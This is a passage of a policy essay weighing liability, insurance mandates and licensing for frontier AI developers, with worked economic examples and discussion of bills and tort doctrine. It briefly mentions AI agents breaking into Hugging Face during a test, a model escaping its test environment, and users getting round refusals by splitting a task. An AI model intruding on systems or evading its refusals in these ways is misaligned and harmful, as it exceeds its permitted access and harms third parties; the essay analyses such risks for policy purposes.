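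Evidence from Texas favours compulsory insurance. A 2001 law required oil and gas companies to buy private insurance against damage beyond their own assets, as the American Economic Association's *Risky business* explains. Boomhower (2019) found in *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* that small companies then produced less and caused substantially less environmental damage. Most of the lost production moved to larger companies with better records. The result is encouraging because the law directly targeted companies' ability to escape liability through bankruptcy. But Texas insurers had decades of experience with oil wells, and an inspector can see whether a company has plugged an abandoned well, whereas nobody can inspect a model's goals that way.

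### What insurers will cover

In 2025 and 2026 many insurers were trying to cover less AI risk. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley had asked American regulators for permission to exclude AI-related claims from some policies. One of Berkley's exclusions would apply to any actual or alleged use of AI. AIG said it had no immediate plans to use its own. In January 2026 Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, began offering optional exclusions for injuries and damage arising from generative AI.

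Specialist insurance for AI exists, but its limits are far below the cost of a catastrophe. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up launched in 2025, offers to insure businesses against up to $50 million of losses from AI agents if the agents pass its audits. Armilla, working with underwriters at Lloyd's of London, covers losses when an AI product makes mistakes or performs worse than promised. These policies mainly protect companies that use or sell AI products.

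In October 2025, people told the Financial Times that OpenAI had obtained up to $300 million of insurance for new AI risks, though another source said the figure was much lower. Even $300 million would cover only a tenth of the $3 billion loss in the chemical plant case. The newspaper also reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were considering setting aside investors' money to pay claims. That would get money to claimants sooner, but it wouldn't increase the companies' total assets.

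Insurers worry most about many claims arriving at once. A car insurer can predict its annual losses because one driver's crash has little effect on whether another driver crashes. If thousands of businesses use the same model and it fails, they may all claim in the same week. Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon told the Financial Times that the industry could absorb a loss of several hundred million dollars at one company, but not an AI failure that caused 10,000 losses at once. A $1 trillion accident would exceed the total capital of the world's reinsurers (the companies that insure insurers), which Aon put at a little over $700 billion at the end of 2024.

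A law that required $200 billion of insurance today would therefore work as a ban. Some people would welcome a ban, but a legislature should decide openly whether it wants one. It could start with a requirement that insurers can meet and raise the amount as they learn more.

### The nuclear model

The United States had a similar problem with nuclear power in the 1950s. Utilities wouldn't build reactors if one accident could ruin them, and insurers couldn't cover the worst case. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 capped liability and arranged funding up to the cap. Congress has renewed the law several times, and the latest renewal, in 2024, extended it to 2065.

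The money comes in two layers:

- Each nuclear site carries $500 million of insurance from a pool of private insurers.
- If an accident costs more, the owner of every large reactor in the country owes up to about $166 million per reactor, in instalments of roughly $25 million a year.

With about 95 reactors in the scheme, the total is a little over $16 billion. The industry owes nothing beyond that, and Congress has promised only to consider further help. The insurance covers anyone legally responsible, including suppliers, so victims don't have to work out which company was at fault to be paid. After a serious release of radiation, the companies also give up most of their legal defences, which makes their liability close to strict.

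The American scheme has never had to cover an extremely costly accident. The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island led to about $71 million in payments and legal costs. Japan's government has estimated the cost of the 2011 Fukushima disaster at more than 20 trillion yen, or over $130 billion at recent exchange rates. The American scheme would have covered about an eighth of that.

*Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) adapts the model to AI. A frontier developer would be strictly liable for any "Critical AI Occurrence", an event that causes a catastrophe or easily could have. It would be the only party liable, it would have to carry insurance, and its liability would be capped well above what it could pay by itself. Trout suggests that raising a cap far above a figure such as $200 billion would make developers do less without making them more careful. Victims lose little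 compensation to a cap if the developer couldn't have paid more anyway, and insurers know the most they could lose.

Placing all liability on one party is close to the opposite of joint liability. In the chemical plant case, the developer's insurer would pay the full $3 billion, and the software company and the plant would pay nothing. The residents would get their money sooner. But liability would give the plant, which forgot to cancel the technician's login, no reason to be more careful next time.

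Trout also expects insurers to act partly as regulators. Insurers that compete for customers are reluctant to pay for safety research that helps their rivals, or to impose strict rules that drive customers away. In nuclear power, one pool provides all the liability cover, so it has no rivals to help or lose customers to, and its engineers inspect plants regularly. The utilities also own a mutual insurer whose members must join the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, an industry body that inspects plants and shares lessons. The institute once told a utility's board and the federal regulator that the utility's top executives had ignored warnings, which helped force the executives out.

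This record is of limited help for AI. Insurers inspected reactors that already needed a federal licence, so their contribution to safety is hard to separate from the regulator's, and Trout doesn't claim insurance can replace regulation. The second layer also depends on having dozens of reactors to share the cost. If six frontier developers shared $200 billion equally, each would owe about $33 billion. A disaster that turned the public against AI could also leave all of them short of money at once.

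*Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout, 2024) proposes that the government charge developers a risk-based fee for harm that no insurer will cover. Experts, including the developers' own, would estimate the risk through surveys that reward honest answers. Because developers pay before anything goes wrong, the fee could work even for a disaster that would leave no courts to award damages. But the fee depends entirely on the estimate, and nobody knows how to tell a one-in-a-million chance of human extinction from a one-in-a-billion chance. Using the earlier value for a life, the first would justify a fee of $80 billion and the second a fee of $80 million.

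### Making rivals pay

Friedman proposes that frontier developers cover the damages an insolvent competitor can't pay. He models this on state guaranty associations, which make surviving insurers pay some of a failed insurer's claims. Developers would have to pay even if they had no part in building the system that caused the harm, unlike under joint liability among the companies that built it.

Suppose one of four frontier developers causes $400 billion of harm but can pay only $50 billion. The law divides the remaining $350 billion among the other three according to how risky each is. If their shares are 50%, 30% and 20%, they owe $175 billion, $105 billion and $70 billion. If the chance of the accident was 0.1%, this raises the industry's expected payment from $50 million to $400 million, which equals the expected harm.

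Companies may be more reckless if others pay for their accidents. Friedman's main solution is to make the responsible developer spend everything it has before anyone else pays, so it has as much to lose as it does now. He would consider exceptions if a developer's bankruptcy would be dangerous, for instance if a hostile foreign company might buy its technology. Its competitors could then pay earlier, as a loan.

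He expects developers to respond by watching each other, agreeing on safety standards and sharing tools that make models safer. A developer now gains little from giving such a tool away, but under his rule it would gain from anything that prevents a competitor's accident. The law might need to exempt these agreements from antitrust rules.

Competitors probably could not watch each other closely enough. They guard their research, and a developer that reduces a rival's risk keeps only part of the benefit. In the example, the developer with a 20% share would gain $200,000 for every $1 million it saved the group. The suggested formula for riskiness is also weak. It uses computation, the number of parameters and AI revenue, which mainly measure size, so a developer that doubled its spending on safety would owe as much as before.

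Guaranty associations offer some discouraging evidence. The economists Soon-Jae Lee, David Mayers and Clifford Smith found in 1997 that shareholder-owned insurers moved into riskier investments after states created these funds, the opposite of what effective monitoring would produce. The comparison with AI developers isn't exact, because guaranty funds generally charge insurers by the premiums they collect and not by risk. The funds also give customers less reason to choose a safe insurer, whereas the neighbours of a chemical plant never chose an AI developer.

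Japan adopted something like Friedman's rule after Fukushima. Its law already made the plant's owner, TEPCO, strictly liable without a cap, but TEPCO couldn't pay. The government lent it money through a new public fund and required other nuclear utilities to contribute every year. Victims received far more than TEPCO could have paid alone. But the other utilities had no reason to check on TEPCO before the accident, because they didn't know they would have to help pay.

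### Moving the danger into a small company

Companies can also deliberately limit how much they stand to lose. For example, a large company might hand its most dangerous work to a small one that would go bankrupt if something went wrong.

Ringleb and Wiggins (1990), in *Liability and Large-Scale, Long-term Hazards*, looked for this pattern across the American economy from 1967 to 1980. Legal changes in the early 1970s greatly increased what companies might owe to workers with diseases such as cancer, which can take decades to appear. By then, a small company might no longer exist. Ringleb and Wiggins measured how often workers in each industry were exposed to proven or suspected carcinogens and compared this with the number of small companies entering the industry. The number of small companies grew faster in the more hazardous industries. They estimated that efforts to avoid liability increased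 the number of small corporations by about 20%.

The study shows where small companies appeared but not why, and, as Hansmann and Kraakman note, it didn't separate independent companies from subsidiaries. In *The Judgment Proof Opportunity*, Van ’t Veld, Rausser and Simon (1997) suggest that small companies could charge lower prices because they didn't expect to pay for their accidents, which would increase their number even if no large company handed over any work. *Organizational Responses To Legal Liability*, by Barney, Edwards and Ringleb, more directly supports the original explanation that large companies handed work to small ones. It found that companies exposed to these claims became less likely to carry out every stage of production themselves.

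Evidence from oil shipping is mixed. Van ’t Veld and colleagues report that the share of tankers trading with the United States that belonged to single-ship companies rose from 29.6% in 1980 to 45.5% in 1991. Most of that period came before a 1990 law that greatly increased liability for spills. *Liability and organizational choice* found that oil companies contracted out less after the Exxon Valdez spill of 1989 led to heavier liability. One reason may be that a contractor with nothing to lose is careless, and its accidents can still cost the company that hired it. Alberini and Austin, who studied toxic spills, found that strict liability hadn't necessarily increased the number of small companies.

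Subsidiaries are a simpler way to protect a parent company's money. *The Limits of Limited Liability* (Akey and Appel, 2017) examines a Supreme Court decision that made it harder to hold some parent companies responsible for their subsidiaries' pollution. Toxic emissions from the affected subsidiaries rose by 5% to 9%, apparently because the subsidiaries invested less in reducing emissions. This is stronger evidence than the count of small companies, because it compares affected subsidiaries with unaffected ones.

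An AI developer could train a model, then give a copy to a new subsidiary that runs the most dangerous services. The subsidiary would need little more than rented computers and could send its profits to the parent every month. If the model caused a disaster, the subsidiary would have almost nothing to pay with.

The ARCH Act would block the simplest version of this, because both the company that trained the model and any parent company that manages the work day to day would stay liable for catastrophes. It would be less effective against a developer that keeps the model but moves its money elsewhere by paying large dividends or borrowing heavily. A minimum asset or insurance requirement would address that directly. Hansmann and Kraakman would go further and make shareholders pay what their company can't, in proportion to their holdings. If damages exceeded a developer's assets by $950 billion,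 a fund with 0.1% of the shares would owe $950 million. Victims could then collect from shareholders' other wealth, but shareholders would have a reason to hold risky shares through companies that own nothing else.

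## When economic theory favours liability, licensing or both

Liability gives a developer too little financial reason to prevent a catastrophe it couldn't pay for. Licensing avoids that problem because a developer must meet the conditions however much money it has, but it relies on officials to choose the right precautions. *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1983) compares liability with safety regulation in general, which includes licensing. In Shavell's framework, the choice depends on who knows more about the risk, whether the injurer could pay for the harm, whether it might escape being sued, and what each system costs to run.

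### Four considerations

Whoever knows more about a risk should usually choose the precautions. In a companion paper, *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1983), Shavell gives the example of a man cutting down a tree that might hit his neighbour's garage. The man knows far more about this tree than any agency could, so it makes sense to let him decide and have him pay for mistakes. Officials are better placed to decide when the danger is obvious, as with speeding past a school, or when assessing it requires specialists in medicine or ecology.

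Liability deters less when the loss could exceed what the injurer owns, as it could if a dam collapsed, or when the injurer might never be sued. Somebody with lung cancer, for example, may not know whether a workplace, medical X-rays or bad luck caused it. If the harm is spread over many people, each may have too little at stake to sue.

Liability is usually cheaper to run because courts act only after an accident. Shavell gives an example in which accidents happen about three times in 10,000 and each costs the legal system $200. That averages about six cents for each party that creates the risk, less than most inspections cost. In *A Fundamental Enforcement Cost Advantage of the Negligence Rule over Regulation*, Shavell (2012) makes a similar point about negligence, since a court examines a defendant's conduct only after harm.

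The table applies these considerations to AI. Its low tier covers specialised or modest models, the middle tier capable general-purpose models behind the frontier, and the top tier frontier models that could contribute to a catastrophe.

| Consideration | Low tier | Middle tier | Top tier |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Knowledge of the risk | Favours liability: developers and customers know their own uses, and an agency can't follow thousands of them | Slightly favours liability: the developer knows its model best, but an agency can reuse tests designed for earlier frontier models | Divided: the developer knows more about the model, a government may know more about attackers, and neither knows the chance of a catastrophe |
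| Ability to pay | Favours liability: the developer or its insurer can cover most losses | Depends on the company: a large one could pay for most accidents, but a start-up with a similar model couldn't | Favours licensing: the worst losses exceed any developer's assets |
| Escape from suit | Divided: victims usually know which product failed, but many claims are worth less than a lawsuit costs | Slightly favours licensing: victims of fraud or hacking may never learn which model was involved | Divided: a disaster would bring an investigation, but some attacks are untraceable and the worst case leaves nobody to sue |
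| Running costs | Favours liability: checking every model would cost more than dealing with the few that cause harm | Slightly favours liability: there are many models to check, though standard tests are fairly cheap | About even: there are few developers to check, and a review costs little compared with a training run |

### Is liability weakest where the bills make it harshest?

In the table, liability works best in the low tier, where the proposals leave ordinary negligence law alone, and worst in the top tier, where they make it strictest. This seems to suggest that tiered liability is backwards, but the result for the top tier rests mainly on developers' ability to pay damages, which matters only for the largest accidents.

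The earlier developer with $50 billion to lose expects to pay only $50 million of the $1 billion expected harm from a possible $1 trillion catastrophe. If its model also has a separate 1% chance of causing a $3 billion accident, like the one at the chemical plant, the developer expects to pay all of that accident's $30 million expected harm under strict liability, but still only about 8% of the combined total. If the chance of the catastrophe were one in a million, its expected harm would be only $1 million, and the developer would expect to pay about 97% of the total. Whether liability fails in the top tier therefore depends on how likely extreme accidents are, which nobody knows.

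A harsher rule can fix only some of liability's weaknesses. If victims of a careless developer could prove negligence only half the time, the developer would expect to pay for half of the $3 billion accident. Strict liability would make it pay the full amount. For the $1 trillion catastrophe, the same change would raise the developer's share of the expected harm from 2.5% to 5%, and no liability rule against the company could raise it further. The proposals are right to strengthen liability for the top tier if the aim is to deter accidents that a large company could survive, but they can't rely on it to deter larger ones.

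*Product Safety in the Age of AI*, by the economists Chen and Hua, reaches a similar conclusion in a formal analysis of products that operate partly on their own, such as self-driving cars. It distinguishes ordinary accidents from an extreme risk of harm so large that full liability is impractical. For ordinary accidents, Chen and Hua find that making companies pay more than the actual harm can benefit society by discouraging excessive autonomy, even if it also reduces research. A well-designed liability rule can then produce the right level of autonomy and the right balance of general safety research. But it can't produce fully efficient results when companies can do research aimed specifically at the extreme risk. In the version published in *The Economic Journal*, Chen and Hua add that regulation limiting the extreme risk can do better.

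### What the developer knows

Supporters of liability can answer that the top tier is where officials are most likely to get the standard wrong. The developer built the model, has the test results and employs many of the people who understand them. Suppose an agency requires every developer to test whether users can get round a model's refusals by splitting up a task. A developer that only has to satisfy the agency can stop there, but if it would also have to pay for an accident, it has a reason to look for other ways round the refusals that the rules don't cover.

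A 2025 post on Oxford Law Blogs makes a version of this argument for Friedman's proposal that developers cover a bankrupt rival's damages. It describes regulators as slow and short of resources, and expects companies to be better able to keep up with the technology. In a theoretical paper on competing lines of research, the economist Joshua Gans finds that liability works better than advance restrictions in most of the situations he considers, although the best policy depends on how large the possible harm is compared with the benefits.

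I think the argument is right about accidents a developer could pay for, but much weaker for those it couldn't. Knowing about a danger helps only if the developer has a reason to act on it. If the developer with $50 billion discovers that the worst accident would cost $1 trillion rather than $100 billion, it has no financial reason to spend more on safety. An agency that knew much less about the model might still choose a better standard.

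An agency can also require developers to hand over what they know. According to *Catastrophic Liability*, regulators can't currently verify companies' safety claims, but a licensing law could make approval depend on providing evidence for them. The agency would still have trouble recognising what a developer had left out, though liability for accidents would give the developer some reason to volunteer it.

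Sometimes neither the regulator nor the developer yet knows how dangerous a system is. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, study a regulator that can't observe how dangerous developers expect their own systems to be. Because developers disagree about the risks, a two-stage approval process leads to the best outcome in their analysis, while a tax on expected harm, which would resemble Trout's proposed fee, does not. The regulator first decides whether to allow immediate release or only a limited trial, then uses the results of any trial to approve or withdraw the system. This answers part of the objection that officials know too little, but it works only if the trial itself is safe, and tests can cause harm, as when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during one.

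### When both tools beat either one alone

Economists call two policies substitutes if society does best by using only one of them, and complements if using both works better than either alone. Complements in this sense can still partly replace each other. For example, if courts become better at making companies pay, an agency may be able to relax its standard without dropping it.

Shavell's companion paper, also from 1984, shows how this can happen. He assumes that companies know how much harm they could cause, while the regulator knows only the range across all companies and must set the same minimum standard for everyone. Liability is imperfect because companies may not be sued or may lack the money to pay. Each company takes either the care the standard requires or the care its expected liability makes worthwhile, whichever is greater.

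To see the mechanism, suppose two developers each have a model. One could cause $1 billion of harm and the other $25 billion, and both developers could pay in full. If a developer spends x million dollars on precautions, the chance of an accident is 0.1/x, so spending $10 million leaves a 1% chance. If the harm is h million dollars, society wants to minimise:

x + 0.1h/x

The best level of spending is x = √(0.1h), which is $10 million for the safer model and $50 million for the more dangerous one. A regulator that can't tell them apart has to set one standard from the average harm of $13 billion, which requires both developers to spend $36 million. The safer model's developer then spends far too much, and the other developer spends too little.

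Liability alone works perfectly if victims always sue. If they sue only 36% of the time, each developer counts only 36% of the harm, so the safer model's developer spends $6 million on precautions and the more dangerous model's developer spends $30 million. A licence that requires at least $10 million of precautions would raise spending on the safer model to the right level, while liability would keep spending on the more dangerous model at $30 million. The regulator can set a much lower standard than $36 million because liability also makes developers take precautions.

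The table shows the total cost of precautions and expected harm for the two models.

| Chance that victims sue | Liability alone | Licensing alone | Both, with the best standard | Best policy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100% | $120 million | $144 million | $120 million (no standard needed) | Liability |
| 36% | $136 million | $144 million | $133 million ($10 million standard) | Both |
| 25% | $150 million | $144 million | $144 million ($36 million standard) | Licensing |

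Liability and licensing are therefore complements when something moderately weakens liability. Very weak liability adds nothing to licensing, because it never leads anyone to do more than the licence requires. The gain from using both is small in this example, at about $3 million.

Shavell's own example has the same pattern. The possible harm ranges from $10,000 to $100,000, and if regulation is the only tool, the best standard requires $86 of precautions. If companies have $80,000 each and victims sue 90% of the time, the best standard alongside liability is $70, and most companies take more precautions than it requires. If companies have $60,000 each and victims sue half the time, the best standard goes back up to $86 and liability makes no difference.

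He also considers the case where the regulator understands a danger better than the companies do. The case for regulation is stronger if companies underestimate the danger, but if they overestimate it, they may be careful enough without a standard. This could apply to AI if intelligence agencies know that a terrorist group is looking for help with a particular pathogen. They might not be able to tell the developer why a safeguard matters, but the licensing agency could require it.

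### When nobody knows what a court will require

Liability can go wrong even when every victim sues and every company can pay. *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation* (Kolstad, Johnson and Ulen, 1987; published as a journal article in 1990) studies a company that faces a negligence rule but can't predict how much care a court will demand, though it expects courts to demand the right amount on average.

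Suppose a developer is taking the right amount of care, which leaves $20 million of expected harm. It thinks there is a 50% chance that a court would still find it negligent. If it spends $1 million less on precautions, expected harm rises by about $1 million, but the developer expects to pay only half of that increase. It therefore saves about $500,000 overall, unless the cut makes a finding of negligence more likely. An increase of 2.5 percentage points in that likelihood would cancel the saving, since 2.5% of $20 million is $500,000.

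If courts are fairly predictable, even a small cut in care makes a finding of negligence much more likely, so the developer doesn't make the cut and may even take too much care to be sure of avoiding liability. If courts are very unpredictable, the same cut barely changes the likelihood of that finding, and the developer takes too little care. Kolstad and colleagues give car accidents as an example of predictable law and genetic engineering as an example of unpredictable law. Frontier AI is closer to genetic engineering, because no court has yet decided what reasonable care requires of a frontier developer after a catastrophe.

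If no court would accept less care than a safety standard requires, adding the standard to liability rules out the most lenient rulings a developer could expect. Any given level of care above the standard then seems to the developer more likely to be found negligent, so it takes more care than the standard requires. The regulator should therefore set the standard below the level of care it wants, because a standard set at that level would lead developers to exceed it.

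In Kolstad and colleagues' analysis, regulation complements negligence liability only if companies would otherwise be too careless. If companies are already too careful, a standard makes matters worse. Ewerhart and Schmitz (1998), in a comment on the article, added a premise that the argument needed. Schmitz later raised the bigger problem that the regulator in this analysis knows the right level of care and could simply require it, so it isn't clear why society would need liability at all. Kolstad and colleagues acknowledge that they leave out mistakes by regulators, which would complicate the case for using both regulation and liability.

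Uncertainty about what care a court will require is a much stronger reason for licensing in the middle tier than in the top tier. A developer that courts presume negligent still has to guess what care would satisfy them, whereas a strictly liable developer is responsible for the harm however careful it was. Adopting strict liability for frontier models would therefore remove this reason for licensing them, though developers' limited assets would still be a reason.

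### Developers with unequal wealth

Schmitz (2000), in *On the Joint Use of Liability and Safety Regulation*, also criticises Shavell for justifying the use of both tools by assuming that courts keep making the same mistake. If victims sue only 36% of the time, courts could multiply damages by about 2.8 in the cases they hear. The two developers would then expect to pay for all the harm they cause, provided they could afford the larger awards, and would spend the right amounts on safety without a licence.

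He proves that if courts set damages correctly and every company has the same assets, using both liability and regulation is never better than using one. For harms a company can pay for, liability already leads it to take the right level of care, and a binding standard would make it spend too much. For larger harms, any standard high enough to help would require more care than liability could induce, so liability would add nothing. Liability is therefore better if the companies are rich, and regulation is better if they are poor.

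This changes if some companies are rich and others are poor. Suppose each of the earlier models has two developers, one rich enough to pay for any accident and one with only $1 billion, and victims always sue. The rich developers spend the right amounts on safety, $10 million and $50 million. Both poor developers spend $10 million, because neither could pay more than $1 billion in damages. The regulator knows the mix of companies but must set one standard for all of them.

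| Policy | Total cost for the four models |
| --- | --- |
| Liability alone | $400 million |
| Licensing alone, with a $36 million standard | $288 million |
| Both, with a $30 million standard | $280 million |
| A $36 million standard for poor developers, liability for rich ones | $264 million |
| Every developer takes the right amount of care | $240 million |

Licensing makes the poor developers more careful, and liability leads the rich developer of the more dangerous model to spend $50 million, though the licence requires only $30 million. The best common standard falls from $36 million to $30 million because a high standard makes the rich developer of the safer model spend more than is worthwhile.

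Setting different standards by wealth would be better still, and each developer would then in effect be subject to either liability or licensing, not both. Schmitz acknowledges that treating rich and poor people differently might seem unacceptable, and suggests that it could violate the constitutional guarantee of equal protection. That worry is less serious when the licence applies to companies and its conditions depend on how much they can pay. An agency could relax some conditions for a developer that proved it had enough assets or insurance to cover the accidents its model might cause.

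Relative to the damage from a $10 billion accident, leading developers are rich and their smaller rivals are poor, so the argument for using both tools applies. Relative to a $1 trillion accident, every developer is poor, so Schmitz's result favours licensing alone for that risk, even in a tier where strict liability is useful for smaller accidents.

### How well the assumptions fit frontier AI

Shavell and Schmitz both assume a regulator that can't examine companies one at a time. That assumption suits an agency responsible for thousands of factories, but there are only a few frontier developers. An agency could review each of their models and set individual conditions, which would remove one of the main disadvantages of licensing. The case for licensing in the top tier is therefore stronger than these analyses imply, and a legislature has less reason to rely on liability to correct a standard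 that fits some developers badly.

The analyses also treat care as a single amount that regulators and courts can measure. An agency can check whether a developer has secured its model weights or run a required test, but it can't easily check whether researchers took an odd result seriously or looked hard enough for hidden faults. This is probably the best reason to keep liability in the top tier even with a strong licence. The licence can cover the precautions officials can specify, and liability can encourage the rest, at least for accidents whose damages the developer could pay.

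Shavell and Schmitz both assume that companies know how much each precaution reduces the chance of an accident. A frontier developer may know that a filter blocks 99% of test requests without knowing how much it reduces that chance. If nobody can estimate the risk, liability can't produce the precise results in the earlier tables, and a licensing agency can't choose the ideal standard either. The developer's main advantage is then that it can learn faster, while the agency's is that it can make the developer wait.

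Money can't compensate a person who dies. D'Antoni and Tabbach, in *The complementary role of liability and safety regulation*, show that when victims receive only partial compensation for death or serious injury, combining a safety standard with negligence liability can be best. But the victims they study can change their exposure to the risk, which makes them more like users of an AI agent than bystanders.

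Most of the older work also focuses on one company that controls the risk. AI developers usually sell access to other businesses, which can change how liability affects safety. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) examines what happens when a model's provider becomes liable alongside the companies that build products with the model. The added liability gives them more reason to invest in safety, but it also reduces profits and leaves them with less to invest. Either effect can be larger. In one case, the provider raises its access fees to cover its liability and nobody's safety investment changes. A licence requiring the provider to take specific precautions would avoid that outcome, although the provider could still pass on the cost.

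Insurance could help liability and regulation work better together. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that liability without proof of fault generally complements safety oversight by insurers. If insurers proved good at reducing a certain kind of harm, that would be a reason to make developers more liable for it. More liability would in turn give insurers more reason to oversee developers' safety. This reasoning doesn't apply to harms that no insurer will cover.

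A licence could also control when a model becomes available. Gans (2026), in *Staged Access and Liability for Dual-Use Artificial Intelligence*, studies this timing for a model that finds weaknesses in software and is equally useful to a bank and to somebody trying to rob it. The bank gets access first, which gives it time to repair the weaknesses it finds. Its liability for a breach determines how hard it works on those repairs.

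Full liability isn't always best, because an attacker who expects the bank to repair its software quickly will hurry, and the extra money the bank spends can exceed the harm it prevents. A longer head start justifies liability at least as high as a shorter one does, because the bank can respond to that liability while the attacker is still locked out. Restricting access and imposing liability can therefore strengthen each other, unlike in Shavell's analysis, where more of one allows less of the other. But this argument requires the bank to be liable, and the ARCH Act would put nearly all of the added liability on the developer, which gives the bank no new reason to use its head start.

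## How bills combine liability with permits, audits and certificates

A law that combines licensing with liability needs to specify how official approval affects a later lawsuit against the company. Approval can have no effect, require the victims to prove carelessness, or defeat their claim altogether. If the law doesn't address this, courts fall back on older rules, under which breaking a safety rule hurts a company's case much more than obeying one helps it.

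### What a broken permit condition proves

In most American states, a company that breaks a safety statute has automatically failed to take reasonable care. This doctrine, negligence per se, applies if the legislature designed the statute to prevent the kind of accident that happened and to protect people like the victim. In *Martin v. Herzog* (1920), a car hit and killed a man who was driving his buggy at night without the lights that New York law required. The state's highest court held that driving without lights was negligence in itself, and that a jury could not overlook it. California instead presumes negligence but lets the defendant offer an excuse, and in some other states the breach is only evidence for the jury to weigh.

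Suppose the developer in the chemical plant case had a permit requiring it to test whether users could get around the model's refusals by splitting up a task, and it skipped the test. The residents would no longer have to persuade a jury that a reasonable developer would have run the test, but they would still have to show that it would have led to a fix and that the fix would have stopped the technician.

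The condition must also be meant to prevent the kind of harm that occurred. In the English case *Gorris v. Scott* (1874), a storm washed sheep off a ship that lacked the pens a statute required. Their owner lost his claim because Parliament had required the pens to stop disease from spreading, not to keep sheep on board. Similarly, a developer's breach of a permit condition about protecting model weights from theft wouldn't help the residents' claim, since nobody stole the weights.

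Operating without a permit may be weaker evidence of carelessness in court than breaking a permit's conditions. In *Brown v. Shyne* (1926), a patient said that a chiropractor with no medical licence had paralysed her. New York's highest court held that the missing licence didn't show careless treatment. The state's legislature later changed the rule for unlicensed medical practice, and an AI bill would need a similar provision. Otherwise a developer that never applied for a permit could be in a better position in court than one that got a permit and then broke its conditions.

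### When compliance is a defence

Obeying a safety rule does not normally make a company immune from liability, because courts treat most safety rules as minimums. If the plant developer passed the required test, but its own staff then found another way around the refusals, a jury could still find the release negligent.

Legislatures can give compliance with safety rules more legal weight. Texas presumes that a manufacturer isn't liable if its product met a mandatory federal safety standard that covered the risk. The victim can overcome the presumption by proving that the standard was inadequate or that the manufacturer withheld information from federal regulators. Michigan went further in the 1990s and barred most suits over drugs that the federal Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had approved, but it later repealed the rule.

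The strongest protection from liability comes from federal preemption, which lets a federal law override state law. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court rejected a patient's state-law claims over a catheter that burst in his artery, because the FDA had approved the device and Congress had barred states from adding their own requirements. The FDA spent an average of about 1,200 hours reviewing each device of that kind. In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), the Court let a suit proceed over a pacemaker part that had gone through a type of review averaging about 20 hours. Making preemption depend on thorough review is a sensible model for AI, since the review gives victims something in exchange for their right to sue.

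### How audits help people who sue

An audit report written before an accident can show that the developer knew about a danger. American courts generally won't let victims use a repair made after an accident to prove negligence, but that rule doesn't cover warnings the developer received beforehand. A developer can sometimes keep the results of a voluntary audit secret by having its lawyers order the audit, but it can't easily do that when the law requires it to submit the audit to the government.

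The LessWrong post *Simple summary of AI safety laws* concludes that the new state and European laws leave liability mostly unchanged and create no new right to sue. It predicts that they will help victims mainly through risk assessments and incident reports, which may become evidence of negligence. The same records can help the developer. A favourable report from an independent auditor would be among the developer's best evidence, unless the victims could show that the developer had withheld information from the auditor.

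### Approval that leaves liability intact

Under the Future of Life Institute's ARCH Act, approval from another agency would not affect a claim over a catastrophe. The bill's findings describe strict liability as applying "without regard to fault, defect, or compliance with industry practice". A state could therefore add a licensing law without weakening the Act. Section 8 also preserves negligence claims, so if the harm were too small for strict liability, residents could use a broken licence condition to prove negligence.

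The Center for AI Policy's 2024 bill probably treats permit holders in much the same way. thezvi's account of its liability section mentions an exception for bona fide error but no defence for developers with a permit. A permit could help a developer claim that exception, because following an approved safety plan would be good evidence that a mistake was honest. The permit process could also help victims, since the agency would consider each applicant's plan for buying liability insurance.

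The Center for AI Policy's 2025 bill is harder to interpret. The announcement lists deployment permits and liability reform as separate provisions and mentions no immunity. But it also promises "a standard of care", and a court might decide that a developer with an audited, government-approved system had met it. The bill could prevent this by stating that a permit is evidence of care but not proof of it.

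### Approval that lowers the standard

Anthony Aguirre's proposal gives approval more weight, because a developer whose safety case is approved by officials can face fault-based liability instead of strict liability. After an accident, victims would have to prove that the developer was careless, and the developer could use the approval to persuade the jury that it had been careful.

Victims can also challenge specific statements in a safety case. If the developer wrote that monitoring would catch a dangerous request within a minute, but its logs show that monitoring was off for a week, the victims have a good claim. Legislators could help victims by requiring the developer to hand over the full safety case as soon as somebody sues.

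### Certificates that buy immunity

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes that a government commission license private organisations to write safety standards and audit developers every year. Developers could choose whether to take part. Those that earned a certificate would be immune from tort claims over other people's misuse of their models, unless they had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent.

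In the plant case, a certified developer would probably owe nothing, because the technician deliberately misused the model. The residents could still sue the plant for failing to cancel his login. They could also sue the developer if its chief executive had known about the weakness and released the model anyway, since that might be gross negligence. The immunity wouldn't have helped OpenAI after the Hugging Face intrusion, because Ball keeps developers liable for harm from their own use of a model and specifically mentions a model that escapes from its test environment.

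Ball argues that AI is a platform technology, like electricity or the telephone network. He says a fraud victim can't sue the phone company that carried the call, and that making one company pay for everything people do with intelligence would be impossible. He also thinks that juries would set standards at random, that victims would sue the richest company rather than the one most at fault, and that a single bad ruling could delay American AI development for months.

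A phone line only carries a criminal's words, but in the plant case the model wrote the program that caused the explosion, which weakens the comparison with telephones. Ball concedes that many of the protected industries are among the most heavily regulated in America, while his own scheme is voluntary. He points out that only about half the money paid in tort cases reaches victims, compared with an estimated 85% in the federal vaccine injury programme. But that programme pays people who lose the right to sue, whereas his certificates would end victims' claims without creating a fund to compensate them.

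Immunity also removes the developer's reason to do more than its auditor requires. Suppose an extra filter costs $2 million and would prevent $10 million of expected harm from misuse, but the auditor doesn't require it. If victims could prove negligence half the time, an uncertified developer would save $5 million in expected damages by buying the filter. A certified developer would save nothing, unless leaving it out amounted to gross negligence. The scheme therefore makes people safer only if the auditors' standards prevent more harm than the threat of lawsuits would have.

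Ball's main safeguard against lax auditors is that all of an auditor's clients lose their immunity if the commission revokes its licence. Each client therefore has a reason to avoid an auditor that approves dangerous companies. The penalty may be too severe to use often, since careful developers would lose their immunity along with the careless one. And if revocation applied only to future accidents, the people hurt in the accident that exposed the auditor's laxity would still have no claim.

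Ball also offers weaker versions. Immunity could end above a limit, such as $500 million in property damage, or the law could merely presume that a certified developer took reasonable care. The presumption is the better compromise because victims with strong evidence could still win. But he expects that some developers might not join without full immunity.

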